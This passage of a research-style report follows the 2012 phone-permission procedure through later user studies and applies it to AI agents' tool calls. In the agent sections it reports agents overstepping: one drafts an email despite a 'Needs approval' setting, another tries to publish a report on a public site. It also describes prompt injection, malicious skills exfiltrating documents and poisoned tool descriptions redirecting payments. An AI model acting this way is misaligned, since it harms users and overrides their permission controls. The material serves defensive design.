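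This is defensible because more friction doesn't always bring more protection. Someone choosing two photo albums is probably paying closer attention than someone dismissing a dialog, and even the most alarming dialog is useless if the owner can't be there when the action happens.

The procedure is harder to defend on another point, because its five questions never lead to a refusal. Felt and colleagues did not want to disable any app features, which is why they consider dialogs and install-time warnings unavoidable. A designer willing to give up a feature could refuse the permission instead. A platform that reviews apps could have its staff check every app that requests an install-time permission, since there are only about five of these. Felt and colleagues, however, wrote mainly for platforms that don't review apps.

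The "or" between the first two questions creates a different gap, because an action that is easy to undo gets an automatic grant even if it is severe. The paper's example of an audit record for the clock shows how this could go wrong. If an app sets the clock back two hours during the night, the owner can correct it in seconds after waking but may already have missed a flight. Requiring both conditions would be too strict, because the phone would then have to ask about vibration, which can't be undone. It would be better to ask how much harm the action could do before the user notices and reverses it.

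Users can't undo an app's disclosure of their data. Wijesekera and colleagues accept that showing which apps have used location is a step forward, but say that such records help most when the user can reverse what happened. Any permission to read personal data therefore counts as non-revertible, and can be granted automatically only if its severity is rated low. Low ratings that reflect ignorance do the most damage with personal data, because an audit record would inform the user too late.

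Felt recognised part of this problem. According to Barrera, Roesner asked at the workshop whether researchers now had all the tools they needed to design new permission systems. Felt replied that where data goes after it leaves the phone was still a problem.

### Giving developers a choice

Felt and colleagues warn designers against offering two mechanisms for the same permission. For text messages, Android let developers either use trusted UI or request a permission, with an install-time warning, that let the app send messages itself. Developers often requested the permission even when their app could function without it. Some may have wanted to design their own screens, and others may not have known about trusted UI. As a result, users saw warnings that trusted UI would have avoided. Felt and colleagues say a platform that can't avoid offering two mechanisms should discourage developers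 from using the worse one.

This advice is hard to follow for permissions such as texting and location, where one use calls for a button and another has to run in the background. A designer could split the permission. The 2012 paper recommends this for phone settings, with separate functions for Bluetooth and Wi-Fi so that each can have its own mechanism. Texting could be split into one permission for messages the user sends and another for messages the app sends on its own. But every developer could then request the broader permission, and the platform would be back in Android's position.

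Roesner and colleagues suggest ways to make permanent access less attractive. The platform could require extra confirmation from the user before granting it, and app stores could more closely examine apps that request it and take longer to approve them. They argue that this would be practical because only five of the 100 popular apps they studied needed permanent access.

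## Did phones adopt the idea, and what did later studies find?

Phones now combine several ways of granting permission, but neither major platform built the system that Felt and colleagues described. Since version 6.0, Android has asked about sensitive permissions when an app first needs them, rather than listing them before installation. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) counts 11 groups of these permissions, including location, camera and contacts. Android grants less sensitive permissions without asking. Android 10 let people allow location only while an app is in use, and Android 11 added one-time grants for location, the microphone and the camera. iOS also asks at first use, and it now asks about far more than the two permissions it covered in 2012. Both platforms now have photo pickers that give an app only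 the pictures the user selects. Android also withdraws permissions from apps left unused for months.

The photo picker closely resembles the chooser in the 2012 paper, but resemblance is weak evidence of influence. File choosers that grant access to a single file are older than the paper, and iOS already used run-time dialogs when the Berkeley group wrote it. Android also departed from the proposal by using dialogs for access to the camera, microphone and contacts, which would mostly have gone through trusted UI under the 2012 procedure.

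The Berkeley proposal's influence on later research is easier to trace. From 2013, the US National Science Foundation funded a project that planned to replace security warnings with trusted UI or audit mechanisms where possible, according to a summary on Grantome, a database of research grants. The project supported the first of the field studies described below. *Exploring decision making with Android’s runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017), by Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, also cites the proposal. Google employees therefore knew the argument, but they were writing after Android had changed, so the citation doesn't show why it changed.

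### Do people expect a button to control access?

Trusted UI assumes that people connect pressing a button with granting access. Roesner and colleagues tested this in two online surveys. In one survey of 139 people, over 40% wrongly believed that an app could read the clipboard only when the user pasted something, which was the most common answer.

The other survey showed 186 people screenshots of real Android apps. Android let an app use the camera or send a text at any time once the user had installed it with those permissions. Most people thought an app could not do either before they pressed the relevant button, and most thought it should not be able to. Most realised that apps could read their location without a button press. They still tended to think a press should be necessary, although they minded less than with the camera or texts.

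People had similar expectations of apps that act on their own. For an app that replies to missed calls by text, 62% wrongly believed Android let it send texts only after a missed call, and 74% thought Android should impose that limit. These results support the separate control that Roesner and colleagues proposed for scheduled or triggered actions.

These results show that trusted UI matches what people already assume, which is an advantage over a mechanism they have to learn. But the surveys asked about screenshots, so they don't show how carefully people use such buttons. Also, 154 of the 186 respondents were men.

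People also often can't tell which software drew what they see. Harbach and Johnson's *Who am I Talking to?* reports two surveys, of 4,400 and 3,057 people, in which respondents were asked whether parts of a screen came from the operating system, an app, a browser or a website. They were right only about 55% of the time. Trusted UI limits the harm from this confusion, because an imitation of the platform's button can't grant anything. But a fake photo chooser could still persuade someone to type in a password, and someone who mistakes a real platform button for part of the app may not realise that pressing it gives the app access.

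### Can people find the app responsible?

Felt and colleagues wanted automatic grants to come with a record of what each app did. Thompson and colleagues (2013) studied how people attribute actions to apps and, according to Wijesekera and colleagues, showed that most users don't understand that an app in the background may have the same abilities as one on the screen. Someone who doesn't know this is likely to blame the wrong app when the phone vibrates for no apparent reason, so the platform needs to name the app responsible, as the 2012 paper recommended.

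An indicator also has to cover every way an app can get the same data. The Android version that Wijesekera and colleagues studied in 2014 showed an icon when an app used the phone's GPS sensor. But apps usually worked out the location from mobile masts or nearby Wi-Fi networks, or reused a position the phone had already stored, so the icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests.

The threat of removal is supposed to discourage developers from abusing automatic grants. People remove apps readily, and participants in the study by Bonné and colleagues uninstalled about two a week. They gave uncomfortable permission requests as a reason for only 4% of removals, but 15% of participants gave that reason at least once. One deleted an app for "abuse of GPS". So developers can lose some customers when users notice misbehaviour, although we can't tell from these figures how much misbehaviour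 went unnoticed.

People seldom change their permission settings. Only 5% of the decisions that Bonné and colleagues recorded were made in the settings menu, and Cao and colleagues later found 8%. Yet when Bonné and colleagues described what information an app could get through a permission it already had, people said they were "not at all comfortable" in 29% of cases. They had often understood a permission less well than they thought. For example, someone who let an app use storage might not have realised it could access their photos.

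### How people answer run-time dialogs

Two studies recorded what people did with Android's run-time dialogs on their own phones and surveyed them immediately after some of their decisions. Bonné and colleagues avoided mentioning privacy when they recruited people. Their main results and those of Cao and colleagues were:

| | Bonné and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 157 in the United States | 1,719 in ten countries and territories |
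| Duration | 6 weeks | 30 days |
| Requests denied, overall | 16% | 16.7% |
| Microphone | 23% | 30% |
| Location | 15% | 15% |
| Calendar | 10% | 25% |

The overall rates are very close. The calendar figures are less reliable because Bonné and colleagues recorded fewer than 15 calendar denials. In the later study, average denial rates varied widely by country, from 12% in the United States to 33% in Hong Kong.

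People's explanations suggest that many thought about the question. In the earlier study, participants most often denied a permission because the app shouldn't need it, because the app would probably work without it, or because they could grant it later. They selected each of these reasons for about 40% of denials. The most common reason for granting a permission was to use a feature that required it, which participants selected for 68% of grants.

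People said they wanted the permission screen to go away in 10% of grants and 13% of denials, which comes close to a direct measure of satisficing. The true share is probably higher, because someone who dismisses a dialog without thinking may give a more respectable reason when surveyed. Even so, these answers are more encouraging than the results for Android's old installation lists, which most people didn't look at.

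But neither study tested whether people refuse harmful requests. A person who installs a video-calling app has good reason to allow the camera, so accepting 84% of requests could be sensible or just habit. To tell which, a study would need to include requests that people should refuse, like the fake Windows prompts in the study by Motiee and colleagues.

Cao and colleagues found that people denied 27% of the permission requests they hadn't expected, compared with 12% of those they had. Surprise affected their answers, but they still granted nearly three quarters of the unexpected requests.

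Cao and colleagues also report that people denied only 7.1% of requests that came with the developer's explanation, compared with 15.4% of the rest. However, some apps show their explanation on a separate screen with a "Not now" button, and never make the official request if the user presses it. The researchers identified 540 such refusals but left them out of the rates. They had 1,804 explanations that led to an official decision, of which 7.1% is about 128 denials. Adding the 540 to both the denials and the total gives

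$$\frac{128 + 540}{1804 + 540} \approx 28\%$$

This estimate is rough, since one person may have pressed "Not now" several times. But it is high enough to cast doubt on the claim that explanations make people more willing to agree. The explanations may just give reluctant users an earlier chance to refuse.

Run-time dialogs also leave people unsure what they have allowed. In a survey for *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, about 90% of respondents knew that allowing the microphone let an app record their voice, but only 63% of those asked about Android and 53% of those asked about iOS knew that the app could also record in the background. The dialog appears while someone is using the app, so they can easily assume that the permission ends when they stop.

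### The same permission in different circumstances

The main challenge to the 2012 method comes from field studies by Wijesekera and others, who questioned whether a platform can always handle a permission the same way when people's views of it change with the circumstances.

In the 2015 study, the 36 participants' phones logged 27 million requests for protected resources in a week. In 75% of the requests, the user had no sign that the app was running, and in 60% the screen was off. Most of these requests were mundane. On the average participant's phone, apps running out of sight checked the network connection 31,206 times a day, or about once every three seconds.

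The picture is different for the sensitive abilities that the 2012 procedure assigned to dialogs. These are the average numbers of times per person per day that apps obtained such data or sent a text:

| Action | App visible | App not visible |
|---|---|---|
| Read the location | 758 | 3,881 |
| Read stored text messages | 378 | 72 |
| Read the browser history | 12 | 2 |
| Send a text message | 7 | 1 |

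Here "visible" means the person was using the app or had another sign that it was running, such as music playing. Location was the only permission that apps used mostly when they were not visible. A dialog that appears while the app is open is therefore especially misleading for location, because it shows people an unrepresentative example of what they are agreeing to.

After the week, participants looked at screenshots of what they had been doing when an app used one of these abilities. They would have blocked 29% of the requests from visible apps and 43% of those from apps they couldn't see.

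Wijesekera and colleagues then looked at cases in which the same person had judged the same app and permission twice. The two judgements matched only 51.3% of the time, which is no better than chance. If people blocked requests at random at these participants' average rate of 35%, two decisions would match about 55% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²). When the app was also equally visible on both occasions, agreement rose to 83.5%. The researchers don't report how many pairs this comparison used, so the exact figures should be treated with caution, but the gap is large.

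This is a serious problem for asking once and keeping the answer. Asking every time is impossible because there are thousands of uses a day, so Wijesekera and colleagues suggested asking once for each combination of app, permission and visibility. They estimated that the average person would have seen 29 dialogs in the first week, 21 of them about location, if the phone asked only when data was about to be exposed. They expected far fewer after that and thought the risk of habituation was low. But they calculated these numbers from logs without showing anyone the dialogs, so the study didn't test habituation.

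The participants also had nothing to lose by saying they would block a request. On a real phone, refusing may stop a feature from working, which probably helps explain why people deny only about 16% of requests in practice. The comparison between visible and invisible apps is more reliable than the absolute rates, because the same people answered both kinds of question under the same conditions.

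Later behaviour on real phones supports that comparison. About 11% of the participants in the study by Cao and colleagues had Android 10, which let them allow location access either all the time or only while the app was in use. They chose the limited option for two thirds of the location permissions they granted. They denied location access altogether about as often as people with older phones, so many of those who chose the limited option would probably have granted full access if it had been the only alternative to denial.

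### Predicting the answer

The platform could try to predict each person's answers instead of relying on a single answer or asking constantly. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) collected decisions from 131 people and trained a model to allow or deny requests on the user's behalf, based on past decisions and the current context. It would prompt the user only when its prediction was uncertain.

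The model predicted people's decisions correctly 96.8% of the time. The research group's summaries differ on how large an improvement this is. Wijesekera's thesis, *Contextual Permission Models for Better Privacy Protection* (2018), reports 80% fewer errors than existing systems, while *Predicting Smartphone Users’ Permission Decisions*, an announcement from the researchers' laboratory, LERSSE, reports a fourfold improvement. Since the model was wrong 3.2% of the time, these figures imply that asking at first use was already right about 84% or 87% of the time, respectively.

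The high accuracy depended partly on who took part. The thesis distinguishes "Defaulters", who allowed or denied almost everything, from "Contextuals", who considered whether the app was visible. A model can predict a Defaulter's decisions after a few answers, but it is most useful for Contextuals, whose answer to one request doesn't reliably predict their answer to the next.

In a further field study, Wijesekera put a model of this kind on the phones of 38 people. It reduced potential privacy violations by 75%, and participants reported no problems with how their apps worked. This is better evidence than a test of prediction alone, because the model's refusals could have broken features people wanted. Still, a model trained on past answers learns what someone tends to accept, including anything they accepted because they misunderstood it.

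*SmarPer* (2017) also learned individual patterns from decisions made as apps ran, but besides allowing or denying access, people could "obfuscate" the data so that an app received only partial information. They did so in almost a third of decisions. Some of the refusals in other studies may therefore reflect the lack of an option between sharing everything and sharing nothing.

### What context changes in the 2012 procedure

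The field studies can seem to undermine the whole idea of sorting by permission. When the screen was on, the statistical model that best fitted people's decisions in the 2015 study used the person, the app and whether the app was visible. Adding the type of permission made the fit slightly worse.

But that study asked only about permissions that the 2012 procedure had already classed as risky enough for a dialog. With the harmless ones excluded, it isn't surprising that the remaining differences between permissions explain little. The result doesn't suggest that people would treat a request to vibrate the phone like a request to read their texts. The severity question is still needed to decide which requests deserve the user's attention, because users don't want dialogs about 31,206 network checks.

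The later evidence supports revising how systems determine whether the user started a request. The platform would decide this each time an app makes a request, instead of the designer deciding it once for each permission. The platform could then treat a location reading during a restaurant search differently from one at 3 a.m.

*User Interactions and Permission Use on Android*, by Micinski and colleagues, examines how a platform might do this by treating button clicks and page changes as evidence of authorisation. They recommend authorising background use separately and, according to Bonné and colleagues, regularly notifying the user about it. This keeps the reasoning of the 2012 procedure but lets one permission have two mechanisms.

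Whether an app is visible is only a rough guide to whether the user initiated its request. A game on the screen can read the user's location even if they tapped nothing that required it, and people wanted to block 29% of requests even from visible apps. A platform that treated every visible app as authorised would allow all of these requests.

Some of the original assignments therefore hold up better than others. Trusted UI remains a good choice for photos, the camera and the microphone when people use them deliberately. Using a single dialog for location is the least defensible, because it treats requests that need no prompt the same way as background tracking that people often object to. Granting minor functions automatically looks sensible, but the later studies focused on sensitive data and hardly tested it.

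However, context doesn't account for differences between people. In the 2015 study, a model based only on who was deciding fitted the answers almost as well as the best model, and much better than one based only on the app. General questionnaires about privacy didn't predict what participants would block, so a platform can't replace individual decisions with a short survey during phone setup.

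## What happens when the procedure is applied to an agent's actions?

Felt and colleagues wrote their five questions for phone permissions and did not apply them to AI agents. The table below applies them to eight tool calls. The answers are this report's judgements about typical cases, not findings from a study.

Suppose an agent works on someone's computer, with access to a software project, an email account and a payment card. The project uses Git, a version control program that keeps earlier versions of the project's files. Git keeps no versions of untracked files. Pushing code means copying recorded changes to a repository, a store of code that other people may be able to read.

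| Tool call | Easy to undo? | Just an annoyance? | User starts it? | User can alter it? | Must work without approval? | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | No | Yes, unless it holds secrets | – | – | – | Automatic grant |
| Edit a file under version control | Yes | – | – | – | – | Automatic grant |
| Delete an untracked file | No | No | Unclear | No | No | Confirmation dialog |
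| Save an email draft | Yes | – | – | – | – | Automatic grant |
| Send the email | No | No | Unclear | Yes | – | Trusted UI (review screen) |
| Buy a ticket | No | No | Unclear | Yes | – | Trusted UI (checkout screen) |
| Push code to a repository | No | Depends on the destination | Unclear | Yes | – | Automatic grant or trusted UI |
| Run a nightly clean-up job | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Advance approval |

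Advance approval takes the place of the install-time warning, because the user agrees before the work starts.

The procedure assigns all four mechanisms across the eight calls, and most of the results are sensible. The user would check the email and the ticket but not see a prompt for every file. Schemes that sort actions only by tool do worse on the same list. In May 2026, the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, listed file reads as needing no approval and every file edit and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) as needing it. *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal agents, lets internal tools such as memory search run freely but requires consent for each call to anything else, including the file system. Under that rule, opening a file interrupts the user as much as buying a ticket does.

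### What an agent can take back

Asking whether an action can be undone works well for files. If an agent ruins a file under version control, the user can restore the last recorded version with one command. Unrecorded work is less safe because some Git commands discard it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a safeguard for this. Before such a command runs, the automated check that reviews the agent's actions receives information about unrecorded changes in the project.

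Designers can extend the same protection to untracked files. *Parallax* (2026) proposes that the system save a copy of any file, setting or database record before an agent overwrites or deletes it. The system would then grant permission to delete an untracked file automatically, instead of showing a confirmation dialog. Saved copies can't recall an email or reverse a request to another company's service, so *Parallax* recommends human approval for such irreversible actions.

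Messages and payments also show that a yes-or-no answer is too crude. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action *a* reversible if some other action, *a*⁻¹, restores the previous state exactly:

$$\text{exec}(a^{-1}) \circ \text{exec}(a) \equiv \text{id}$$

Here "exec" means carrying out an action and "id" means that nothing has changed overall. An action is compensable if no exact reversal exists but a further step leaves things in an acceptable state. For instance, the agent can send a correction after a mistaken email or cancel a ticket for a fee. *Task-State Governance* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents that operate apps through the screen, and classifies a completed financial settlement as irreversible. It also says the undo screen should mark the effects it can't reverse, so that users don't assume undoing restores everything.

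Under the 2012 question, compensable actions should count as hard to undo, because a cancellation may take one click and still cost £80, and a correction may arrive after the recipient has acted on the first email. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which sorts tool calls into five reversibility classes, warns that a compensable action can cause serious harm before anyone compensates for it, so it keeps reversibility separate from severity and authorisation. In the 2012 procedure, by contrast, an action's severity doesn't matter if the action is easy to undo.

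*Always-On Agents* (2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep memory and other state over long periods, and finds that only 27 (6%) provide any way to roll back. It also describes how an agent can restart and repeat a step it had already completed, such as a payment, a failure that a phone button rarely causes. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's changes may disturb another's.

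Reading is easy to misclassify. *Revisable by Design* puts actions that leave the outside world unchanged in a class that never needs rollback. This is correct for the state of the files, but no later action can restore the secrecy of a password that an agent has read. In the table, reading a project file gets an automatic grant because the likely harm is low, even though the user can't undo it. Reading a file of passwords should not get an automatic grant, even though the agent would use the same tool.

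### The same push, routine or a leak

Severity is harder to assess for agents because the harm often depends on a call's arguments. Pushing code to a team's private repository is routine, but pushing the same code to a public one can expose trade secrets, and deleting it later doesn't remove copies other people made. Before a push runs, Anthropic's automated check therefore looks at whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

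Severity also depended on the recipient in the wearables survey, but there were only four recipients. An agent may push to any repository on the internet, and the severity depends on the contents as well as the destination. The severity of buying a ticket also varies, because the ticket may be a £3 bus fare or a £3,000 flight.

The Berkeley group gave "vibrate the phone" a single severity score, but a designer can't do the same for "push code", because the harm from one tool can range across almost the whole scale. Anthropic graded the harm in a set of real coding sessions from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file was an example of a 0, deleting rows from a company's live database was a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code was a 10. An agent could do any of these with a shell command.

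The answer to the severity question is therefore useful only for a particular call, or for a narrow group of calls such as pushes to one named repository. The 2012 procedure lets a designer sort 83 permissions in advance, but a designer can't do all the sorting for an agent, because some of it has to happen while the task is running, when the arguments are known.

### Who started it?

On a phone, the person who presses "send" both starts the action and consents to it. An agent separates the two. A user who says "arrange my work trip" has started a task, but if the agent then decides to email a colleague about dates, it is unclear whether the user initiated that email.

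Users' requests all ask for a result, but they differ in how much of the action they specify. "Send Ana this message" specifies the action and its content, so it is close to pressing a send button, and asking again adds little. "Tell Ana I'll be late" calls for a message but leaves the wording to the agent. "Sort out Thursday's clash" also leaves the choice of action to the agent, which might write to Ana, move the other meeting or do both.

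In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) describe a product in which this ambiguity affected what the user saw. While testing five commercial agents, they set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", and Claude created an email draft without asking. When asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from the prompt. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but the browser's records showed that the system had marked the call as not requiring approval. Sending the email on the same inference would be much riskier than creating a draft, which does little harm. A user who chooses "Needs approval" presumably expects that setting to decide whether Claude asks.

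Anthropic's analysis of coding sessions treats initiation as a matter of degree. Its graders scored how explicitly the user had asked for an action separately from how much harm it did. Separate scores can distinguish deleting a database at the user's request from deleting it while fixing a bug. In an example Anthropic gives from its own staff's use of Claude Code, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The user had initiated the task of sharing the report, but not the attempt to publish it.

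Sometimes an agent takes an action that the user didn't start. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes personal agents that wait for events, such as a scheduled time or an incoming message. If a customer's email prompts an agent to look up an order and reply, the customer started the action, not the user. Trusted UI doesn't suit such actions, just as it didn't suit the malware detector on a phone.

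In the exercise, the ambiguity doesn't change the result for the email or the ticket, which get trusted UI either way because the user can alter them. It does matter for the untracked file. If "tidy this folder" counts as starting the deletion, the procedure leads to trusted UI, but the user has no reason to press a delete button after handing over the job. It is safer to treat the user as having initiated an action only if they specified it, though this adds some extra dialogs.

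### Drafts and plans

The question about altering an action also applies well to agents. An email draft works like the review screen on a phone, because the user can correct the text or the recipient before the email is sent. An agent buying a ticket can stop at a checkout screen that shows the date and price. For longer tasks, an agent can present a plan and let the user remove a step.

People seem to treat plans differently from individual permission requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual requests. This fits the Berkeley group's view that people pay attention when a choice is part of their task. However, the figures don't show that users are better at finding dangerous steps in a plan. Users may reject a plan because they want a different design, and most individual requests are probably harmless.

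A plan is also less exact than a draft. "Email the team about the new date" leaves the recipients and wording open, so a user who approves it hasn't approved the message itself. The agent may also depart from the plan when something goes wrong, as with the failed upload. For severe actions, a platform would need to show the final arguments and prevent the agent from changing them after approval. The platform should generate the approval screen itself from the tool call, because the agent's summary could be wrong.

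### Work while nobody is there

The last of the five questions causes the most trouble. Few phone permissions had to work unattended, but people often use agents so that they can leave them running. Nuro, which Anthropic presents as a customer, has research agents that work overnight, when nobody is awake to answer a dialog or edit a draft, and return finished code changes for review in the morning.

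The procedure would still let an overnight agent read and edit project files automatically, but almost everything riskier would need advance approval, the mechanism that Felt and colleagues ranked last. For the nightly clean-up job, a user might approve "delete files" in the evening without imagining which files the agent will choose.

Advance approval can be better than Android's lists if it is specific. A user could set up a standing rule that lets the job delete files more than 30 days old from one temporary folder. A standing rule is a single decision that covers all later actions of a kind. The control could appear where the user schedules the job, as Roesner and colleagues proposed for timed actions on phones. A rule like this is practical for a routine job but not for open-ended research, where neither the user nor the agent knows the steps beforehand.

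Another option is for the agent to propose changes instead of making them, as Nuro's agents do. Engineers can inspect the proposals in the morning before deciding whether to accept them. An agent that handles email could similarly leave drafts overnight. This delays some results, but the user can review the actual work instead of approving it in advance.

### One tool for every class

Phone permissions are narrow enough to judge one at a time, since an app that can vibrate the phone can't use that ability to read email. An agent with a shell, however, can run any command its user account allows. With that one tool, it could read the project file, delete the untracked one, push the code and schedule the clean-up job. A single approval class for the shell will be too strict for listing files or too loose for deleting them.

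A browser creates the same difficulty. Michael and Roesner tested ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer, and found no way to set permissions for it. The agent opened Gmail freely in this mode but needed permission to use it outside the mode. Requiring permission for one way of reaching an account is of little use if the agent can reach the account another way.

Users also write broad rules for themselves. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking. It reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs any program the agent gives it, so Anthropic considers such a rule essentially equivalent to allowing everything. Someone who thinks they have approved a harmless program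 may have approved all eight actions in the table.

Checking the text of each command gives only limited protection. According to teaching slides from UT Austin, rules that do this govern the tool call but not the processes it starts. A command to run a script looks the same whether the script sorts a spreadsheet or uploads it.

### Harmless steps, harmful result

Judging each permission separately keeps the task manageable, but permissions can be harmful in combination. An agent's job may include both reading a confidential file and posting to a public forum, but posting the file's contents to the forum would be a leak.

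*AGATE* (2026) calls an attack compositional if it spreads a harmful effect over several operations, such as reading a file, changing a setting and forwarding a message. Each operation can be legitimate on its own, and whether the result is harmful depends on their order, their arguments and what the user authorised. Phone apps can combine permissions too, but an agent routinely links tools together, and the chain may be different each time.

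One remedy is to track where data came from. Some of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed label data and tools so that private data can't go to a public tool, though public data can still go to a private one. In the forum example, reading would remain automatic and the platform would stop the post because of what the agent had read earlier. Somebody still has to assign the labels, and Michael and Roesner found that users could often label their own request but not outside data or tools.

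### An agent that someone else can mislead

Bad reviews and removal from the app store can deter a phone app's developer, but an agent's request may come from neither the user nor the developer. In an attack called prompt injection, a web page or email contains text written to look like an instruction, and the agent may follow it. Pirch and colleagues explain that this works because language models receive instructions and data in the same stream of text and can't reliably separate them.

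An audit record would then identify the wrong culprit. It might show that the agent forwarded a private document, when the cause was a sentence on a web page the agent had read. Uninstalling the agent doesn't deter whoever wrote that sentence. An agent may also behave well for months and then misbehave when it reads a hostile page, so past good behavior is weaker evidence of safety for an agent than for an app whose code has not changed.

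The old deterrents work better for skills, which are packages of instructions, often with scripts, that extend what an agent can do. Skills come from identifiable publishers, marketplaces can review them, and users can remove them. Review is worthwhile because the security service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026, according to Pirch and colleagues. But reviewing a skill reveals less than reviewing an app, because the model chooses which tools to call as it works. The same skill can lead to different actions depending on the task, the model and whatever else the agent has read.

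### Phone-style permissions for agents

Despite these differences, several research groups have borrowed directly from phone permissions. Pirch and colleagues propose that each skill declare the permissions it needs, that the user approve them, and that the software running the agent enforce them at every tool call. A weather skill, for example, would have no access to private email. They expect the familiar problems of users tiring of approval requests and granting too much, and recommend permissions that are specific and tied to behaviour people can observe.

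The existing format for skills doesn't do this. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) notes that in Claude Code, the format's "allowed-tools" field lets the tools a developer lists run without a prompt but doesn't restrict the others. Filling it in therefore reduces the number of prompts without limiting what the skill can do, although the field's name suggests a limit.

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller system. Each skill has a manifest, a file that lists its permissions and sets each one to allow, confirm or deny. The manifest can also limit a permission, for example to one folder. When prompted, the user can allow the action once, allow it for the session or refuse, and a session approval keeps the original limits. For shell commands, a separate AI model inspects the command and any script it runs to work out which permissions they need.

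The researchers tested this on 50 skills into which someone had inserted malicious instructions. In one case, a skill for editing documents told the agent to run a "backup" script that sent the document to an attacker. The skill's manifest didn't include sending data to the web, so the system blocked the script. Across three agents, with 150 runs for each type of attack, the results were:

| Type of inserted instruction | Successful attacks without SkillGuard | Successful attacks with SkillGuard |
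|---|---|---|
| Blended into the skill as a plausible step | 53 (35.3%) | 31 (20.7%) |
| Inserted bluntly | 55 (36.7%) | 27 (18.0%) |

In the test, every request for a declared permission was approved, so the improvement came from enforcing the manifests, not from users refusing requests. The system also reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agents completed from 108 to 100 out of 124, and the whole drop occurred in one of the three agents.

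More than half of the attacks that had worked without the blunt wording still succeeded, and the researchers' examples show why. A skill for handling email contained an instruction to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address. The system couldn't distinguish this from sending a message the user asked for, because both use the same permissions. Pan and colleagues suggest limiting which web addresses a skill can contact. That would stop a script from uploading data to a stranger's server, but it wouldn't stop this attack if the forwarded mail goes through the user's normal email service. To stop that, the rule would have to limit the recipients or the number of messages.

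*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Each server declares general abilities, which are based partly on Android's permissions. When a server starts, the user approves a particular folder or web address, and the server runs inside a container, an isolated environment that blocks access to everything else.

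The general declarations are not enough because they would look much the same for most servers, as Android's install-time warnings did for most apps. In manifests generated for 296 popular servers, 83% of the servers needed outgoing network access and 74% needed to read files. Approving one folder or address shows the user more precisely what they are allowing and limits the server's access.

In tests with malicious servers, the container stopped attacks that tried to reach a forbidden file or address, but it failed when an attack used an action the server was allowed to take. One poisoned tool description contained instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to another account. The transfer still went through an approved service, so changing the recipient broke none of the container's rules.

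### Narrower tools, tighter rules and isolation

These designs suggest partial answers to the problem of general-purpose tools. Pirch and colleagues recommend replacing unrestricted commands with narrow interfaces for writing files, using the network and handling passwords. An agent could then list files without asking but have to open a review screen each time it sends an email. However, each narrow tool takes time to build, whereas a shell lets an agent handle tasks that no designer anticipated.

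Rules about arguments, such as limiting a tool to approved folders or recipients, make the remaining tools safer. Isolation covers some of what those rules miss, because it limits a script's effects even when nobody has predicted them. It can also change the answer to the first of the five questions. If an agent works on a copy of a project inside a container, deleting a file there does no lasting damage, so the platform can allow it automatically.

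Pirch and colleagues tested four open-source personal agents with their recommended settings, counting an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. OpenClaw, which doesn't use isolation by default, failed all five tests of whether an attacker could reach protected files, settings or passwords. NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a container, failed one. An attacker could make all four agents, including NemoClaw, send unauthorised messages, which suggests that isolation protects the computer better than the people an agent can contact.

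None of the four isolated one tool's results from the next tool either, though isolation would help against harmful combinations. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call only the data it needs. An agent that books a restaurant could then pass on the time and number of guests without exposing the rest of the calendar.

For the code push, a designer could combine all of these measures. A dedicated tool would push to the team's private repository automatically and open a review screen for any other destination. The agent's container would hold no passwords for other repositories and would block other routes to them, so a shell command couldn't bypass the tool. Unless another check examined the contents of each push, the agent could still push a customer's bank details to the private repository, where every colleague with access could read them.

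## Who should rate the harm of an agent's action, and how reliably can it be done?

Before a designer can sort emails, purchases and code pushes into approval classes, someone has to judge how much harm each could do. The Berkeley researchers asked users to make that judgment. For agents, a designer could also use categories written by experts or have a language model label the tools.

### The nearest thing to the 2012 survey

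Nobody appears to have published a survey of agent actions as large as the 2012 survey, in which 3,115 people rated 99 specific harms, and the closest surveys measure something different.

For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much they wanted to automate 45 tasks an agent might do, from finding recipes to suggesting a diagnosis. Each person judged nine tasks, so each task received about 58 judgements on average. They didn't ask people how bad a mistake would be. Some of the reluctance to automate had little to do with harm, since people wanted less automation when they thought it would make a task less fulfilling. Worries about privacy didn't predict people's preferences once the researchers accounted for other factors. A designer who treated these answers as severity scores might require a permission prompt for a poem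 but not for an email. The paper also describes an earlier audit of 844 occupational tasks, which likewise measured what workers wanted to automate.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) is closer to the Berkeley method. Users of AI agents read about categories of failure and rated how serious each was from 1 to 5. They also rated how easy each would be to notice, which matters when permission is granted automatically. But these ratings are for types of failure, so they don't give a designer a score for actions such as sending an email or deleting a file.

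A full survey would be harder to run than the one in 2012 because the harm depends so much on the details of the action. Combining 50 actions with four recipients and three amounts of money or data would produce 600 scenarios. If each scenario needed 150 ratings and each person rated six scenarios, the survey would need 15,000 people.

### What people let an agent see

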